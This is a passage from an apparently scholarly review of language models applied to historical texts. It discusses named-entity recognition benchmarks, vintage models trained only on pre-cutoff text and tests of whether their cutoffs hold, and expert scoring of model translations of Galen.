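The researchers also asked T0 to name the language of 1,000 modern Wikipedia sentences in each language. It correctly identified 83% of the French sentences, 74.1% of the German ones and only 35.4% of the English ones. De Toni and colleagues suggest that T0 is especially sensitive to variation in English input, but a bias towards certain answers would be a simpler explanation. A model that defaults to "French" in uncertain cases will do well on French sentences and badly on English ones, even if it is not good at recognising French. A table of T0's wrong answers would help to settle this, but the paper gives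 only the percentages of right answers. The paper's conclusion that T0 can be used as it is to identify languages is hard to reconcile with the English result. Its favourable view of T0's date guesses was also not supported when they were compared with a constant guess.

### One worked example on HIPE-2022

Later models followed instructions better, but their answers still needed cleaning up. *It's All About the Confidence* (Santini, van Erp and Alam, 2026) reviews earlier tests of ChatGPT and several open models on HIPE-2022. These models could generally recognise people and places, but researchers had to repair the format of their output and remove types of name that the models had invented.

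Zhang and Colavizza (2025), in *Named Entity Recognition of Historical Text via Large Language Models*, tested DeepSeek-V3 on HIPE-2022, which consists of six datasets in German, French, English, Swedish and Finnish. There are 13 combinations of dataset and language. Most of the texts are newspapers from the 18th to the 20th century, but one dataset contains 19th-century scholarly commentaries on Greek classics.

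The zero-shot prompt listed the permitted labels without defining them and asked for a list of names, each with its label. The few-shot prompts added one, three or five complete articles with the correct answers. A program searched the text for each name the model returned and discarded those it couldn't find. If the model corrected an OCR error in a name, that name would therefore count as missed, while a name the model made up would usually not lower its score.

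One randomly chosen example raised the average strict F1 from 0.434 to 0.554. Choosing a similar article as the example gave 0.559 or 0.561, depending on how the researchers measured similarity, which is not a significant improvement over a random one. But the gains were very uneven:

| Texts | Strict F1, no example | Strict F1, one random example | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| German commentaries | 0.241 | 0.671 | 0.43 |
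| English commentaries | 0.292 | 0.605 | 0.31 |
| French commentaries | 0.403 | 0.665 | 0.26 |
| Finnish newspapers | 0.387 | 0.438 | 0.05 |
| Average of all ten combinations without commentaries | 0.470 | 0.527 | 0.06 |

The three sets of commentaries account for almost two thirds of the total gain. More examples did not help, perhaps because the prompts became too long. The average was 0.542 with three random articles and 0.534 with five.

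### Unfamiliar labels or unfamiliar language?

The one German article given as an example most likely raised the score from 0.241 to 0.671 by showing the model how the annotators used their labels, since a single article can't teach a model much German. The same jump occurs in English, the language such models usually handle best. Without an example, DeepSeek scored 0.292 on English commentaries, compared with 0.516 and 0.623 on two sets of English newspapers.

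An English commentary in the dataset shows how easily a fluent reader could mislabel a text. The writer, who is editing "the Fragments", thanks "Mr. R. Ellis" for remarks in "the Cambridge Journal of Philology, Vol. IV". The annotators marked "R. Ellis" as a person, the journal as a work, and "Vol. IV" as a "scope". A reader who had only the list of labels might include "Mr." in the name, mark "Fragments" as a work and miss the volume number. Only the journal, one of this reader's three answers, is correct under strict matching, which gives an F1 of 0.33. Fuzzy matching also accepts "Mr. R. Ellis", which raises F1 to 0.67.

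Fuzzy scores support this explanation. DeepSeek's fuzzy F1 on the German commentaries was higher than its strict F1 by 0.151 without an example and by 0.072 with one. The model had apparently learned where the annotators began and ended a name. But fuzzy F1 also rose, from 0.392 to 0.743, so boundaries explain only part of the improvement.

The HIPE scoring program also sorts errors into five kinds: invented names, missed names, wrong types, wrong boundaries, and wrong types combined with wrong boundaries. Examples reduced missed names and wrong types the most. We would expect fewer wrong types if the model had learned the label rules. The drop in missed names is harder to interpret, because the example may have shown the model what to look for, or it may have shown the model how to copy names exactly as printed, so that the program discarded fewer of them.

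Zhang and Colavizza report that examples in the prompt reduced errors most in English and less in languages with fewer resources. This difference may reflect familiarity with the language, but it could also come from the texts, since commentaries make up one of the three English datasets and none of the Finnish or Swedish ones. A cleaner test would use a French commentary as the example for finding names in a German one. If it helped as much as a German example, the benefit would be unlikely to come from seeing German.

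Differences in score between languages are also a poor guide here to how much text in each language a model saw in training. On NewsEye, a dataset of newspapers in four languages, DeepSeek's zero-shot fuzzy F1 was 0.513 in German, 0.581 in Finnish, 0.634 in French and 0.664 in Swedish, although German has much more text online than Finnish or Swedish. Trained systems also did worst on the German newspapers, which suggests that those pages or their labels are unusually difficult.

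The prompt also told the model not to return an empty list because there are "always some entities in the passage". That is a reasonable assumption for complete newspaper articles, but not for an archive that processes single paragraphs or advertisements. When a passage contains no names, the instruction encourages a wrong answer. Zhang and Colavizza didn't test the prompt without it, so its effect on the scores is unknown.

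### Comparison with trained systems

Supervised systems, which are trained on labelled data, did better than prompting on 12 of the 13 official test sets. On average, their strict F1 was 0.13 higher than the best prompting result, and their fuzzy F1 was 0.12 higher. On French newspapers from HIPE-2020, the supervised system had a strict F1 of 0.808, compared with 0.595 for prompting. Prompting did better only on Sonar, a set of German newspapers, with 0.580 against 0.529. These comparisons slightly favour prompting, because Zhang and Colavizza report whichever prompt did best on each test set.

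Trained systems had a smaller lead where they had less chance to learn the dataset's conventions. On the English newspapers from HIPE-2020, for which the organisers provided no training set, the gap in strict F1 was only 0.07. Training can also work with relatively little labelled text. In *Weakly Supervised Named Entity Recognition for Historical Texts*, Sorbi, Moccozet and Marchand-Maillet (2026) kept more than 80% of the fully supervised F1 with only 10% of the annotations. If the same were true of the French HIPE-2020 newspapers, a system trained on a tenth of the labels would reach a fuzzy F1 of at least 0.73, about the same as DeepSeek's best result. An archive that already has to label pages for a test could label some more and try both training and prompting.

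### Latin at EvaLatin 2026

Prompting did far better than its competitors at EvaLatin 2026, part of a workshop on language technology for historical and ancient languages. According to LT4HALA's *EvaLatin*, teams could use any method and any data, and had a week to label the test texts. These contained about 26,000 tokens from Tacitus, Pliny the Elder and Ovid. Chan, whose zero-shot results on the small sample appeared earlier, submitted only few-shot results to the contest:

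| F1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Next-best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 classes, strict | 0.908 | 0.895 | 0.714 |
| 11 classes, fuzzy | 0.941 | 0.936 | 0.771 |
| 28 classes, strict | 0.856 | 0.865 | 0.384 |
| 28 classes, fuzzy | 0.878 | 0.887 | 0.432 |

Chan's prompts, unlike Zhang and Colavizza's, defined every label. The 28-class prompt, for instance, classified adjectives by the names they derive from, so "Platonic" belongs under persons and "Iberian" under places. Chan's prompts also asked for a label for each token, on a separate line, where Zhang and Colavizza's asked for a list of names. With token labels, the model has no names to respell or translate, and a sentence without names has no marked tokens.

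The prompts contained three random example sentences from older Latin datasets whose labels cover only three of the 11 classes. For the other eight classes, and for the finer distinctions among the 28 classes, the models had only written definitions. The strict F1 of 0.865 on these 28 classes suggests that definitions can provide much of the benefit that an example gave DeepSeek.

The sample results point in the same direction. With definitions already in the prompt, adding the three examples raised strict F1 on the 11 classes from 0.804 to 0.844 for Claude and from 0.772 to 0.785 for Gemini. Claude's gain was one more correct name and seven fewer wrong answers, which could be chance. The models and texts differ from those in the DeepSeek study, so a proper test would compare prompts with and without definitions on the same data. The sample also predicted the final result poorly, since Gemini's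 strict F1 on the 28 classes was 0.705 on the sample and 0.865 in the contest.

The other teams had little labelled data to train on, which makes the margin of victory less impressive. Trusca, Depauw and colleagues (2026), from KU Leuven, were the runners-up on the 11 classes. In *Contextual Probing for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition in Latin*, they replaced each word of a sentence with known names of each type and measured how well the names fitted the context. On the 28 classes, for which they had no training data, they used only these measurements and came third. After the contest, Chan trained LaBERTa, a smaller model for Latin, on the older datasets. It reached a strict F1 of 0.749 on the 11 classes, above the runner-up, although it could predict only three of them.

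The contest provides little evidence of how the models perform on unseen Latin, since their training data almost certainly included these famous works. It probably did not include these labels, because both models came out before the organisers released the test data in February 2026.

Obscure Latin can give a different result. *Across Generations* (Cui and Ströbel, 2026) labelled 1,000 Latin inscriptions, many of them fragmentary and inconsistently spelled. A fine-tuned BERT model clearly beat all other methods, including prompted language models. Its F1 was 91.1% when common classes counted for more and 68.7% when all classes counted equally, so it still had trouble with rare ones. The labels describe the internal structure of Roman names, a convention that a model is more likely to learn from many examples. The labels, the damaged texts or a lack of exposure to such Latin could therefore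 explain why the prompted models did worse.

### GPT-5.5 at HIPE-2026

HIPE-2026 included newer models but set a different task. *Overview of HIPE-2026* (Opitz, Ehrmann and colleagues, 2026) explains that systems received the names of people and places and had to decide whether a person had been at a place, answering "true", "probable" or "false". For newspapers, systems also had to decide whether the person was there around the time of publication. The score averages the recall for each answer, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one.

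One team gave GPT-5.5 a few examples in the document's language. It scored highest on English newspapers (0.749), but an open-weight model led across English, French and German, with 0.748 to GPT-5.5's 0.700. On a surprise set of French literary and historical works from 1542 to 1797, GPT-5.5 scored 0.816, the next team 0.698, and random answers 0.363. The surprise set includes Rabelais, so earlier exposure to the texts may have helped here too.

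The best prompt differed between the two kinds of text. On the newspapers, the GPT-5.5 team did best with all examples in one message (0.700) and worst when it asked about one pair of names at a time (0.654). On the older French works, asking about one pair at a time gave the best result. This reversal may be due to chance, since the French set has only 30 documents, but a prompt that works best on one period still needs retesting on another.

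Scores again depended on how the labels were defined. In one passage from Rabelais, a character sees a mare that has arrived at a port. The annotators considered it "probable" that he was at the port, since someone could have brought the mare to him, but 59% of the submitted answers were "true". When Opitz and colleagues rescored the same answers with "probable" and "true" merged, the top newspaper score rose from 0.748 to 0.842.

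### A procedure for prompts and scoring

1. Set aside some labelled pages for development. Choose the prompt, the examples and any matching threshold on these pages, then leave them unchanged for the test. Report how many versions you tried.
2. Take the label definitions from the annotators' guidelines, including rules about boundaries and difficult cases, such as whether "Mr." is part of a name. Run the test with the bare labels, with definitions, and with definitions plus one example. A large gain from definitions alone means that the labels were a major part of the difficulty.
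3. Ask the model to label every token, or number the tokens and ask for the numbers. Check that the output has as many tokens as the input, because one missing line can shift all later labels.
4. If the model returns names as text, locate each one in the source sentence before looking at the correct answers. In a sentence that contains both "Bern" and "Bcrlin", the answer "Bern" then belongs to "Bern" and can't count as a hit for Berlin. Let each answer match only one name and each name only one answer. Count answers that match nothing as wrong, including those with invented labels, and report their number. Give results for exact and approximate matching.
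5. Tell the model that a passage may contain no names and specify what it should return in that case. Include such passages in the test about as often as they occur in the collection. Recall is undefined for a passage without names, so report separately how many of these passages the model left unmarked.
6. Publish the model's raw answers, so that others can score them again under different rules.

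## Using models whose training period is known

Audits can't prove that a web-trained model never saw a text. Vintage models avoid much of this problem because they are trained only on text from before a chosen date. A model with a 1930 cutoff should have no knowledge of the Second World War or of computer programs, so researchers don't need to search its behaviour for traces of them. They still have to show that the cutoff holds. This is easier than auditing a model because they can check the documents before training, but none of the recent projects has excluded all later text.

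Researchers can use a vintage model, one trained only on old text, to test whether abilities learned from that text carry over to later language, facts and tasks. Most archives instead want to know how well a model trained on modern text handles old documents. To help answer that, researchers can give the same old text to a vintage model and a modern model of the same design, then compare the results.

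*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie-1930, the largest vintage model that its developers know of, released in April 2026. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a smaller English model. The *Wieszcz-XIX* project trained a similar model for Polish, and *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes one for classical Chinese.

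| Model | Language | Intended period of the text | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | English | up to 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | English | 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest) | Polish | 1800–1918 | 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens |
| Lüshi-1840 | Classical Chinese | before 1840 | 983 million | 1.24 billion tokens |

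### Dating the documents

Scanned books usually have a publication year in a library catalogue, so developers start by filtering on that year. But for journals and other serials, the catalogue may give the year the series began, which lets later volumes pass the filter. TypewriterLM has a 1913 cutoff, yet it could answer that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version could give information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced these answers to two likely sources in their corpus, a later volume of a US series on mineral resources that started in 1882 and the journal of the House of Representatives, which started in 1789.

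A correctly dated book can still contain later text, such as a library stamp or an editor's footnote. Luo and colleagues removed many such additions with fixed rules. For talkie, Levine and colleagues built a classifier that uses short word sequences to detect documents that contain anachronisms.

Lists of words used to flag later documents need testing against real period text. In the Polish corpus, "Stalin" was useless as a marker because the name appears in the press of 1914. Later dates aren't conclusive either. A newspaper from 1908 could mention a loan with repayments until 1968, and an encyclopaedia's "1989" was an OCR misreading of 1289. *Wieszcz-XIX* therefore excluded any document containing a word such as "Hitler" or "Gestapo", but excluded documents for later dates only if they contained several and their spelling also looked modern. These exclusions and the removal of duplicates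 cut 3,733 of 298,102 documents. A later check of one source's catalogue still found 90 documents that were certainly too recent, including eleven volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s. The project estimates that text from that source that is too recent makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the training text.

Open collections of classical Chinese don't give publication dates, though some give a dynasty. Liu initially assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty (502–557). The resulting corpus effectively ended in 1644 but had 20th-century material scattered through it.

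For the second attempt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 classified 9,643 books by date from their titles, catalogue categories, lengths and first 160 characters. Liu left out the 825 books that the model couldn't date, and used lists of later reign names, scholars and publishers to remove further books and paragraphs. Afterwards, Liu also searched for markers that the rules didn't use, since searching for the same names would only confirm that the rules had run. This search found four books that may date from after 1840, prefaces from the 1840s, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

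### Post-training without modern text

A base model, which has had only pretraining, continues whatever text it receives. Developers normally use modern examples to teach it to answer questions, which would give a vintage model modern knowledge and habits. Levine and colleagues instead trained talkie on questions and answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopaedias and other old books with a regular structure. But they then trained it towards the answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged better, and finally on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that using Claude left a modern influence, and report that an earlier version with 7 billion parameters came out of the judging stage "speaking in listicles".

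Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule for TypewriterLM. An answer could contain only words from the historical passage it was based on, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". Claude Opus wrote questions for the first 1,000 answers. Luo and colleagues then trained the historical model on these examples to write questions for many more answers, which gave 287,860 question-answer pairs after filtering. The rule keeps modern vocabulary out of the answers, but modern models still helped choose which pairs to keep. The base model is safer for a strict test of transfer, although it is harder to get answers from.

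### talkie and its modern twin

Levine and colleagues trained talkie on English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works published by then are in the public domain in the United States. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a collection of recent web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

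On standard tests, talkie scored lower than the twin on average, but about as well on core language understanding and numeracy. It did worse on tests of knowledge, where many questions concern things that didn't exist in 1930. Removing the anachronistic questions roughly halved the gap. The rest doesn't necessarily come from the period of the training text, because the two models' texts also differ in quality.

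To estimate the effect of text quality, Levine and colleagues trained models on three versions of the same pre-1931 works. On average over 63 tests, models trained on conventional OCR output had only 30% of the learning efficiency of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. They don't define learning efficiency precisely, so the figures can't be converted into test scores, but an effect this large could explain much of talkie's remaining deficit. A twin trained on web text with artificial OCR errors would be a fairer comparison. Newer OCR systems based on language models are more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that they tend to insert modern facts into old documents.

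The wording of a test can also put a vintage model at a disadvantage. Luo and colleagues examined this with HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a description, often of an everyday activity. They first removed questions that required knowledge from after 1800. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rewrote 2,048 of the remaining 5,362 in the style of an earlier period, so that "baking cookies", for example, might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The percentages of right answers were:

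| Model | Original | Modern topics removed | Rewritten in older style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| talkie-1930, base | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 |

Removing modern topics made little difference, but rewriting the questions to imitate old prose cut Qwen's lead over TypewriterLM from 30 points to 14. The last two columns cover different numbers of questions, but when Luo and colleagues compared both versions of the same 2,048 questions, the change was significant for every model except talkie. A modern model did the rewriting, so Qwen's loss on genuine old text could be larger or smaller.

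### Learning Python from examples

Researchers can also test a vintage model on a task that didn't exist when its training text was written. Levine and colleagues gave vintage and web-trained models of several sizes HumanEval, a test of short programming problems in Python. The prompt included a few random Python functions as examples, so the test was few-shot, but the vintage models had probably seen no Python in training. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was right.

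The vintage models solved far fewer problems than the web-trained ones, though their results improved slowly with scale. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus to a minus.

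Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The scoring makes that hard to judge, because a model that solves a problem in only 1% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). A useful baseline would be a program that copies an example from the prompt and makes one random change. If talkie solved many more problems than this program did, that would be better evidence that it had learned something about programming from the examples.

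### Checking whether the cutoff holds

Levine and colleagues also measured talkie's surprisal on nearly 5,000 short *New York Times* descriptions of historical events. They used bits per byte, the total surprisal in bits divided by the text's length in bytes, which doesn't depend on how a tokeniser divides the text. Surprisal rose for events after 1930, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

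A rise could also occur because descriptions of recent events are harder for any model to predict. Luo and colleagues therefore included a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B, in a similar test with 2,344 events from Wikipedia. Its surprisal stayed fairly flat across event years, while that of the vintage models was higher for events after their cutoffs. However, the scored text included the year of each event. A number such as 1964 is unusual for a model trained on text from before 1914, so the years alone may explain part of the rise.

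Average surprise can rise even if some later text has leaked into the corpus. When asked who was US president in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed laws from the New Deal. It can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. When the model came out, the developers had not released the training data (Willison, 2026, *Introducing talkie*), so outsiders could not search it for the source of these answers.

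To look for leaks more systematically, Luo and colleagues asked vintage models about 1,744 of the Wikipedia events. Under the more lenient of two scoring rules, an answer had to contain some correct, specific information that wasn't in the question. The percentages of such answers were:

| Model | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, base | 8.8 | 0.3 |
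| talkie-1930, instruction-tuned | 53.3 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, instruction-tuned on 287,860 pairs | 20.3 | 0.6 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM (London texts, 1800–1875) | 0.5 | 0.0 |

TimeCapsuleLLM has the lowest figure in the last column, but this is weak evidence that its training data is the cleanest, because it could hardly answer questions about its own period either. Dividing the second percentage by the first roughly corrects for this. If the instruction-tuned models recalled leaked events as reliably as earlier events, talkie would have been exposed to about 1.7% of the later events and TypewriterLM to about 3%. The true figures could be higher, since models tend to forget facts that appeared only once or twice in training, or lower, since some correct answers may be lucky guesses. The estimates also rest on only about nine answers from talkie and seven from TypewriterLM.

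Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level successor in summer 2026, but in December their page still listed it as a plan.

### Polish before 1918

The Polish project compared its models with two modern ones, Bielik (1.6 billion parameters) and the smaller papuGaPT2 (124 million). It measured their surprise at 14 terms from the period and 14 from after 1918, each in a sentence written in period style. The results in bits per byte were:

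| Model | Period terms | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| Historical model, 349 million parameters | 0.89 | 3.95 |
| Bielik | 1.39 | 1.26 |
| papuGaPT2 | 1.50 | 1.22 |

The historical model's surprise was lower than the modern models' on the period terms and much higher on the later ones. A model that was worse overall would not show this reversal. The project's medium-sized model (107 million parameters) showed the same pattern when compared with papuGaPT2, so size doesn't explain it. The project had used some of the 14 later terms to exclude documents, which would make the result partly circular. But the largest model's surprise was almost the same (4.00) on 14 other words, including the Polish for "penicillin" and "radar".

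This test measures familiarity with vocabulary more than knowledge of events. The Polish phrase for "Second World War" scored only 0.73 bits per byte because each of its words was common in 1900. Free continuations better show what the model doesn't know. Asked to complete a sentence about when Poland joined the European Union, the model gave 1669 and treated the union as a dynastic one. It dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince.

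The same study suggests that much of a vintage model's advantage on period text may come from spelling and print quality. On scanned documents withheld from training, the largest historical model scored 1.150 bits per byte and Bielik 1.577. On period literary works that editors had transcribed in modernised spelling, the two models scored almost the same, at 1.091 and 1.109. Bielik is more than four times as large and may have seen these freely available works in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spelling. But the result is a reason not to treat the gap on scanned text as a measure of how much the language changed.

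Examples in the prompt didn't fully compensate for modern training. Old Polish print often has "komisya" (commission) where modern Polish has "komisja". After four passages with only the old spelling, the largest historical model used the modern form in 3% of cases, Bielik in 45% and papuGaPT2 in 77%.

### Why a rise in surprise doesn't identify the cutoff

Liu tested the Chinese model's cutoff with the annals in *Qingshi gao*, a history of the Qing dynasty that scholars compiled between 1914 and 1927. The annals describe events year by year from 1645 to 1911. The work itself is not in the training text, but many of its sources are. The probe works in three steps:

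1. Measure the model's surprise in bits per character on entries about events up to 1820, and separately on entries about events after 1840.
2. Divide each figure by the surprise of a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same entries. This allows for some entries being harder to predict than others.
3. Divide the later result by the earlier one.

For Lüshi-1840, the relative surprise was 0.958 for the earlier events and 1.326 for the later ones:

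surprise ratio = 1.326 / 0.958 ≈ 1.38

The 95% interval runs from 1.33 to 1.44. Other modern models had ratios close to 1, as one would expect if they had read about both periods. But every model trained mainly on old text had a ratio above 1, whatever its cutoff:

| Model | Training text | Surprise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Lüshi-1840 | Selected for an 1840 cutoff | 1.38 |
| Four modern models | No historical cutoff | 0.99–1.01 |
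| Small model "to 1644" | As Lüshi-1840, without books labelled Qing | 1.09 |
| Small model "to 1840" | As Lüshi-1840 | 1.33 |
| Small "extended" model | As "to 1840", plus later court records and books | 1.16 |
| A GPT-2 model of old Chinese | A collection that includes *Qingshi gao* | 1.09 |

The "to 1644" model had seen neither period, so its rise can't mark the end of its training text. The GPT-2 model had been trained on the test work and still showed a rise. The modern reference model may have learned more about the late Qing than about earlier times, which would raise the ratio for every model compared with it. Another possible reason is that old-text collections often cover the last decades of the dynasty thinly. Liu could not separate these two explanations. A ratio above 1 therefore doesn't show that a model's training text ends in 1840, or even that it ends before the later events.

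The shape of the curve over time doesn't identify the cutoff either. Liu also tested SikuGPT2, a model of modern Chinese that was trained further on an imperial collection whose first set was finished in 1782. Its surprise rose from the 1820s, as Lüshi-1840's did.

The three small models, which have the same design, give more reliable evidence. The extended model was trained on the same text as the "to 1840" model plus 2.7% more, mostly court records of the later reigns. The two models had almost the same surprisal for events in every decade up to the 1810s. The "to 1840" model's surprisal was 7% higher for the 1820s, when the additional records begin, and 10% to 20% higher for the decades from the 1840s on.

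This comparison also shows why the main model's knowledge becomes sparse around 1820, two decades before its nominal cutoff. Court historians compiled each reign's chronicle after the reign had ended, and the chronicles for 1821–1850 did not appear until 1856. Even a corpus of everything written before 1840 therefore contains little about the 1830s. The same delay should affect any vintage model that learns mainly from books.

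None of these measurements would reveal a small amount of later text. Liu discovered the contamination of the first corpus with a simpler test, in which each model continued a list of Qing reign names that stopped at the emperor of 1840. The first model's most probable next character was the first character of the following reign's name, while Lüshi-1840 ranked that character 203rd. Even this test would not detect the prefaces and editorial notes that remain in the second corpus.

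### Series of models with different cutoffs

To find out when a model acquires a fact, researchers can use a series of models with successive cutoffs. ChronoGPT, which Arunkumar and colleagues used in their central-bank study, has yearly versions from 1999 to 2024, and TiMaGPT consists of twelve English models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. For earlier periods, StoriesLM includes small models with cutoffs between 1900 and 1963, and Ranke-4B includes larger ones with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946.

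With a series of models that have successive training cutoffs, researchers can ask the same question of the last model trained before an event and the first one trained after it. But the later model may have more training text and be better in general. Researchers should therefore compare the two models on events that could be covered by the training data of both, and subtract any difference from the gap they found on the original question. According to Luo and colleagues, the largest model in the recent yearly families has 4 billion parameters.

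### Chronologic and two ways of scoring

*Chronologic* (September 2026) measures how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Its 866 questions are based on 187 texts, and the researchers excluded well-known authors. Each question describes the context that the answer must fit, such as a history published in 1922 by an Indian nationalist. Models have to fill in a missing phrase or sentence in some questions, write a passage that fits the context in others, and supply facts or draw conclusions in others.

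To check whether modern models had memorised the books, the researchers blanked out obscure names in 60 passages. Four models made 240 attempts to fill in the names and got none right. This makes it unlikely that the models had memorised the exact wording, though the books may still have been in their training data.

Likelihood scoring compares the probabilities that a model assigns to an authentic answer and to wrong or anachronistic ones. The table shows how often the authentic answer was the most probable, in percent:

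| Open-weight model | Missing text | Passages for a context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, base | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| talkie's modern twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |

The comparison with the twin is the most direct test of whether a model trained on modern text can handle old text. The twin has the same design as talkie but did worse in all three categories, with the largest gap on missing text. Style probably accounts for much of that gap, because modern language models generated many of the wrong answers and a web-trained model tends to assign higher probability to modern wording. Fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B on period text raised its score on missing text almost to talkie's level, but its score on knowledge and inference fell slightly.

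When models write their own answers, the order reverses. Another language model judged the content of these answers, either by comparing them with the authentic ones or by placing them on a scale of better and worse answers. The scores out of 100 were:

| Model | Missing text | Writing for a context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930, instruction-tuned | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
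| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Authentic answers get an average writing score of about 90, which is the practical ceiling, and even the best commercial models score well below this. They tend to exaggerate the period's style, for example with too many *thees* and *thous*, but they follow complicated instructions much better than talkie does.

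The likelihood test covered only open-weight models, so the two tables don't show whether vintage models would beat the best commercial models on it. Talkie did poorly in free writing, but it is a small model with limited instruction tuning and its twin was not in that test, so the result doesn't show that old training text is a handicap. The two methods suit different purposes. Someone who studies how acceptable an opinion was in 1880 needs realistic probabilities, while a museum that wants a chatbot needs only one plausible answer.

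Training a model on a century of text isn't enough to teach it to distinguish between decades. The study's date predictor placed talkie's answers 12.6 years too late on average, compared with 4.0 years for GPT-6 Astra. The researchers suggest that talkie sounds too modern because more of its training text comes from later decades.

They also gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong context descriptions. Its writing score fell from 68.0 to 54.3, and its other scores fell by 6 to 7 points. These drops show that the model used the particular context in the prompt. Levchenko's experiment with date labels lacked this kind of control.

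### Size and subject mix

Even talkie is small by current standards, so a failure on a new task may reflect its size more than a limit on what a model can learn from old text. Its Python results improved with scale, but nobody knows how far that trend will continue. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

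Smaller languages and earlier periods have far less text, and repeating it helps only up to a point. In the Polish project, a second pass over the corpus improved predictions about half as much as using a model two to three times as large. Differences in size also complicate comparisons between vintage models. On a test of grade-school science, talkie scored 55.8% and TypewriterLM 43.3%, but talkie has nearly twice as many parameters, almost five times as much training text and a cutoff 17 years later.

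Subject matter is harder to control than size. The developers of *talkie* warn in their software notes that the model and its twin differ in their mix of subjects as well as in period. If the twin does better on medical questions, for example, the reason may simply be that its corpus contains more about medicine. The other corpora are also uneven. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's library, and nearly four fifths of the Polish text comes from one digital library in Kraków. Official histories, commentaries and religious canons dominate the Chinese corpus. None of these models represents everything people wrote in its period, let alone what they said or thought.

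A stronger design would be to train two models on texts that match in subject, genre and print quality and differ only in date, such as issues of the same newspapers from the 1880s and the 1920s. Training each model more than once would show how much results vary by chance. Liu did this for the "to 1840" model and got surprise ratios of 1.326 and 1.331. Experiments at this scale are affordable. The three Polish models cost about $104 in total to train, and each of Liu's small models took about four hours on one H100 processor.

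## Tests in which language and period change together

For Ancient Greek, the two-by-two grid of languages and periods has an empty cell because nobody today writes medical prose in second-century Greek. Researchers therefore can't use a modern version to measure how much of a model's difficulty comes from the text's age. They can still hold one factor constant at a time. They can compare texts from the same language and period, follow one language through the centuries, compare two languages within one period, or ask the same question in two languages.

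### Twenty passages of Galen

Galen of Pergamum (c. 129–216) was a Greek physician whose works make up about a tenth of surviving Greek literature from before 350. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) uses ten passages of about 220 words from each of two of his works. *On Mixtures* sets out a theory of biological qualities and has two recent English translations. *On the Composition of Drugs according to Kinds*, here called the drug book, consists largely of recipes for plasters and has never appeared in English.

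GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each translated every passage, which gave 60 translations. The prompt did not mention Galen or medicine. The test was zero-shot only in the sense that the prompt contained no worked examples, since all three models had almost certainly been trained on a good deal of Ancient Greek.

At least two specialists marked the errors in each translation without knowing which model had produced it, then settled their disagreements. The score is:

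score = 100 − 100 × (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 25 × critical errors) / number of words

Gemini's translation of the drug book's eighth passage had 5 minor, 2 major and 4 critical errors. Its published score implies a length of about 336 English words:

score = 100 − 100 × (5 + 10 + 100) / 336 ≈ 65.8

One critical error in a translation of this length costs about 7.4 points, so an otherwise perfect recipe with one badly wrong ingredient could still score 92.6. Zainaldin and colleagues counted 87 as a pass, but also reported a stricter rule under which any critical error means failure:

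| | *On Mixtures* | Drug book |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 95.2 | 79.9 |
| Critical errors in 30 translations | 5 | 57 |
| Translations that passed | 96.7% | 63.3% |
| Translations that passed under the stricter rule | 86.7% | 43.3% |

Critical errors account for 78% of the drug book's penalty points, so the size of the gap between the two works depends heavily on the weight of 25 given to each critical error. The drug book had only 56% more errors in total.

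Two passages of the drug book, the eighth and the tenth, caused most of the gap. They averaged 33.8, and without them the book's average rises to 91.4, only 3.8 points below *On Mixtures*. Removing the worst passages from only one work is bound to narrow the gap, but if we also remove the two worst passages of *On Mixtures*, its average rises to 96.3 and the gap is 4.9 points, still less than a third of the original 15.3.

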